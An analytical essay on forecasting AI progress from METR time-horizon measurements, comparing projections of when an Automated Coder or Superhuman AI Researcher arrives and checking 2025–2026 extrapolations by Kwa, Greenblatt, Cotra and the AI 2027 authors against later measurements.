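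Kwa reports that changing this one parameter moves the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2028 to 2049. The note counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with 8. A model with fewer parameters is easier to examine, but it still lacks data on long horizons.

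One of the model's authors replied to Kwa that the range has no real upper end, because the parameter also allows slower-than-exponential growth, which can delay the date by any amount. With the author's own settings for everything else, a purely exponential trend gives an Automated Coder in 2035. The author advised against putting much weight on that date, since it also depends on other subjective choices, including the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

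In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for the Automated Coder from three years to one. The group also shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The formula shows how much of this came from each change. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. At 5.5 months per doubling, a plain exponential reaches three work years after 68 months. The shorter doubling time cuts 15 months from that, and the lower threshold cuts another 7. The result is still late 2029, a year and a half after Kokotajlo's median. The remaining difference has to come from easier later doublings and AI's contribution to research, the parts of the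 model with the least data behind them.

In August 2026 the group stopped relying on horizons alone, because it was unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and because people disagree sharply about the shape. Its preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every 5 months. The same formula applies:

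$$5 \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

or spring 2028.

Forecasters who switch from horizons to uplift face much less uncertainty about the threshold but more about the starting point. The group's full model puts the threshold at 32 rather than 20, which adds only three and a half months. For the starting point, a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in a survey. The excess over 1 is 0.2 at the top of METR's range and 3 in Anthropic's survey, a 15-fold difference that moves the projected date by 20 months.

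The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because horizons, uplift and revenue gave about the same date. The group conceded that it might have favoured parameters that confirmed its existing beliefs, and this is hard to rule out with so many subjective inputs.

In the update of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. It had also given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The unexpectedly large speedup was the main reason all the forecasters moved to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028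 at between 35% and 65%.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
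| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share many inputs, mainly METR's estimate for one company and what that company's staff say about their own productivity. The February date is the weakest because it comes from outcomes that the modelers had considered very unlikely three months earlier, so it depends on the tails they chose for their distributions. When the modelers also required the runs to match an effect of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

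None of these methods uses time horizons, and extrapolating horizons gives a later date. Kokotajlo's spring threshold, one work year at 80% success, is 8 to 10 doublings above the best public models' 80% horizon of 3 to 7 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than the Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive in the first half or middle of 2029. Assuming faster progress can't explain the whole difference, because the straight-line extension of research taste assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027. Much of the difference comes from the choice of scale and where the forecasters put the threshold on it.

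## How earlier extrapolations compared with later measurements

People have been extrapolating time horizons since March 2025, long enough to check the early projections against METR's later measurements. Because the forecasters chose different target dates, the simplest comparison applies each one's rule to the same month. September 2026 is convenient because METR's trend implies that a model with a 27-hour horizon came out around then.

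### METR's projection of March 2025

In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. They projected that the horizon would reach one work-month in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The latest version adds OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, shortens the doubling time to 207 days, and gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031 for the work-month horizon.

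At 212 days per doubling, a 59-minute time horizon would grow to 6.3 hours by September 2026. The measured horizon was 27 hours, which is 2.1 doublings higher and which the trend would have reached in December 2027.

The same paper also reported a faster trend for 2024–2025, with horizons doubling every 104 days. Extending this trend gives a horizon of 43 hours for September 2026, which is 0.7 doublings above the measured value. Assuming the trend continued, the paper estimated a 50% chance that horizons would reach one work-month in 2027 or early 2028. METR trusted this trend much less than the slower one because it was based on only six models.

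METR preferred the slower trend partly because it fit older models when extended backwards. In early work, METR had measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks longer than a minute. Their horizons doubled about every six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three months, so no extrapolation looked safe. METR then wrote very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. When it extended the 2023–2025 trend, a doubling every 191 days, back to 2019, the trend fit those models well. This was good evidence that the pace had been fairly steady until 2023, but it couldn't establish how fast horizons would grow in the future.

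METR thought that training models to act as agents was more likely to speed up the growth of time horizons than to slow it, and that AI's help with AI research would shorten the last stretch to a work month. It expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, and it warned that its error bars did not account for any of these changes. METR's example started from o1, a 2024 model with a 39-minute horizon. If horizons doubled every 218 days, o1's successors would reach a work month in 4.8 years, and METR pointed out that a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years. A doubling time half as long would take off 2.4 years, which puts the work month in spring 2027, close to the current trend's date of June 2027.

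### Two expectations of a faster 2025

The forecast behind *AI 2027* used a super-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. It predicted an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. That required four doublings in ten months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 15 minutes.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see any model reaching eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None did. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of the 4 hours the curve gave for the end of 2025. The best public models of November 2026 probably have 80% horizons of 3 to 7 hours, so horizons reached that level roughly nine months late.

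Another commenter in the thread checked the scenario's figure for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes. The scenario called for 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best score by then was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out.

*AI 2027* was too slow, however, in predicting how much AI would speed up AI research, which is the effect that horizons were supposed to predict. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up is now as large as the scenario had expected it to be five months later. Their calculation depends on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and most of the evidence for that estimate is redacted. If the calculation is right, horizons would have misled anyone who used them in 2025 to judge whether the scenario was on schedule, because a large speed-up arrived at a much shorter horizon than the scenario had assumed.

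Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also thought very fast progress possible in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes his earlier view that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August if companies successfully scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to reach 8 hours, half a year later.

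### Two corrections that went too far

After GPT-5, Greenblatt revised his forecast. He estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But he thought o3 might have caused a one-time bump, with ordinary progress since, so he forecast 170 days per doubling for the next two years. That implied a two-week (80-hour) horizon around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

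A reader asked whether extrapolating from GPT-5 put too much weight on one release, since OpenAI might have been aiming for a small, cheap model that matched its competitors. The objection has held up well. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than four months after GPT-5 with twice its horizon on the same suite. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to 12 hours by September 2026, less than half of what METR measured. If the current trend continues, horizons will reach 80 hours in about March 2027.

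Part of his forecast still looks about right. He gave a 25% chance that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require the time horizon to double every 96 days. At METR's current pace of one doubling about every 110 days, models starting from an 80% horizon of 3 to 7 hours would reach that level between February and June 2028.

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the best measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If horizons kept doubling a little less than twice a year, as they had since 2019, the best would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. METR's staff had similar expectations. In an informal poll in late 2025, around a dozen of them gave, on average, a 68%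 chance that the best horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

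The January and March forecasts were both for the end of the year. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, but if a model released in late December is on METR's trend, its horizon will be about 50 hours, roughly twice the January median and half the March guess.

The March guess put a lot of weight on one reading near the top of a saturated suite. Growth from 5.3 hours to 12 in ten weeks is a doubling every two months. With the 8 hours 20 minutes that METR got by using one slope for all models, it would be a doubling nearly every four months, which is about the current trend. (Opus 4.5's own figure would also change somewhat under that method.)

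She also had evidence from agents that had built a browser and a compiler. These projects were very precisely specified and would have taken people weeks or months, so she thought the time horizon on such projects was already over 100 hours. Her guess was about METR's tasks, which are less precisely specified.

### The seven-month trend and the faster one

The early-2026 essay that attributed tenfold annual growth to reinforcement learning predicted that growth would start to slow in 2026 and fully return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of 34 hours for September 2026 at tenfold annual growth, compared with 14 hours if the seven-month doubling time had returned immediately.

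The table compares the rules. Its last column shows how far ahead each rule has been tested, measured in doublings from the forecaster's starting point to 27 hours.

| Forecast | Starting point | Doubling time | Projection for September 2026 | Error against 27 h | Doublings tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, main trend (March 2025) | 59 min | 212 days | 6.3 h | 2.1 doublings too low | 4.8 |
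| Kwa and colleagues, 2024 models only | 59 min | 104 days | 43 h | 0.7 too high | 4.8 |
| Greenblatt (August 2025) | 2.3 h | 170 days | 12 h | 1.2 too low | 3.6 |
| Cotra, path to her January median (2026) | 4.8 h | 174 days | 16 h | 0.8 too low | 2.5 |
| Tenfold growth a year (early 2026) | 5.3 h | 110 days | 34 h | 0.3 too high | 2.3 |

The newer, faster trend predicted later measurements clearly better than the seven-month trend. Forecasts that blended the two were too low, but their error was at most about half that of the seven-month trend. Forecasts of growth faster than the recent trend, such as those in *AI 2027* and Greenblatt's forecast of 8 hours, were too high. Extending the pace of the latest year or two would have worked best, although in March 2025 that meant relying on data from six models.

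Easy doublings in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may explain part of the faster trend's 104-day doubling time, since the models of 2024 had horizons of roughly 5 to 40 minutes. They don't seem to explain all of it, because growth continued at nearly the same speed afterward, with horizons doubling about every 119 days from 59 minutes to 27 hours. All the doublings tested in the table are also above 30 minutes, where each one takes about the same gain in ability.

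The five rows are less independent than they look because they all depend on one measurement. The two trends from March 2025 would be equally wrong if the best horizon in September had been 16.5 hours. The faster trend is therefore closer unless the measured 27 hours is too high by more than a factor of 1.6, which is within the range of error that ErnestScribbler found for the human times. The slope is better evidence for the faster trend, since seven months is well outside the interval that Kinniment and colleagues give for the doubling time.

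### How the revised suite changed older figures

METR measured the extrapolations' starting points and the outcome on different task suites. When it replaced the TH1 suite with TH1.1, it published old and new figures for more than seven models.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | −1.2 |
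| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | +0.2 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | +0.1 |

The second version of GPT-4 was well ahead of the first on TH1 but is level with it on TH1.1, which removes eight months of apparent progress.

The revision to GPT-5's horizon matters most for the forecasts. In the five and a half months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, horizons grew by 1.3 doublings on TH1 (one every 126 days) and 1.8 on TH1.1 (one every 89 days). Greenblatt concluded from GPT-5's TH1 result that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than usual, but the TH1.1 result would have looked like a sharp acceleration. Starting his 170-day doubling rule from the revised 214 minutes gives 18.5 hours for September 2026 and reduces his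 error from 1.2 doublings to 0.5, so the change of suite accounts for more than half of the original error.

The change to TH1.1 weakens an argument that Kwa and colleagues made for trusting the trend. They were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy or hard for AI should raise or lower every model's horizon together. Instead, the change lowered the horizons of the oldest models it covered and raised those of the newest, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times moved doubling times by less than 10%, so the slope seems to depend more on the choice of tasks than on how METR times them.

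A revision of this size can't explain the seven-month trend's error of 2.1 doublings, which is well over three times GPT-5's shift. The trend's starting point also barely changed. The errors of 0.3 to 0.8 doublings are about the size of the shifts in the table, so they aren't enough to determine which of those rules was best.

TH2 changed the tasks again, which affects how to check the one prediction of a slowdown. The published horizons of 12 hours in February 2026 and 27 hours in September suggest a doubling time of about six months, which would mean growth had already slowed most of the way to its old pace. If the February figure, for Claude Opus 4.6, was really 8 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time over the same period was a little over four months. METR's November fit gives 3.6 months, so the slowdown probably hasn't started, but the forecaster allowed until 2027 for it to start.

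### No test yet at a work month

Going from 59 minutes to a work month takes 7.4 doublings, and the longest test so far covers 4.8. The milestone forecasts depend on the remaining 2.6, which lie almost entirely above 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian's data stop and nobody has measured how much ability a doubling takes. A good record up to 27 hours is evidence that the recent pace lasts for a year or two, but much weaker evidence about tasks of a different length.

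Cotra's 100-hour forecast, which is 0.7 doublings short of a work month, will be the first tested against a result near that length. METR's original range for a work month begins in late 2028, so it can't be confirmed before then, but it could be proved wrong sooner. If the trend holds, a model will reach a work month in June 2027, more than a year before that range.

It is uncertain whether anyone will be able to score that test. In the poll of METR's staff, respondents gave an average chance of about 60% that METR would report anything like today's measure at the end of 2026. Greenblatt, writing when the suite's useful limit was around 8 hours, didn't expect good benchmarks for month-long horizons and thought horizons beyond a month at 80% reliability would no longer mean much.

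Cotra doubts that one person's hours are the right unit for tasks that long. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a team can divide a month of ordinary software work and almost always divides a year of it. One of her METR colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. A job that takes one person a month and a large team a week would then count as a week, and every forecast stated in one person's hours would need converting before anyone could check it.
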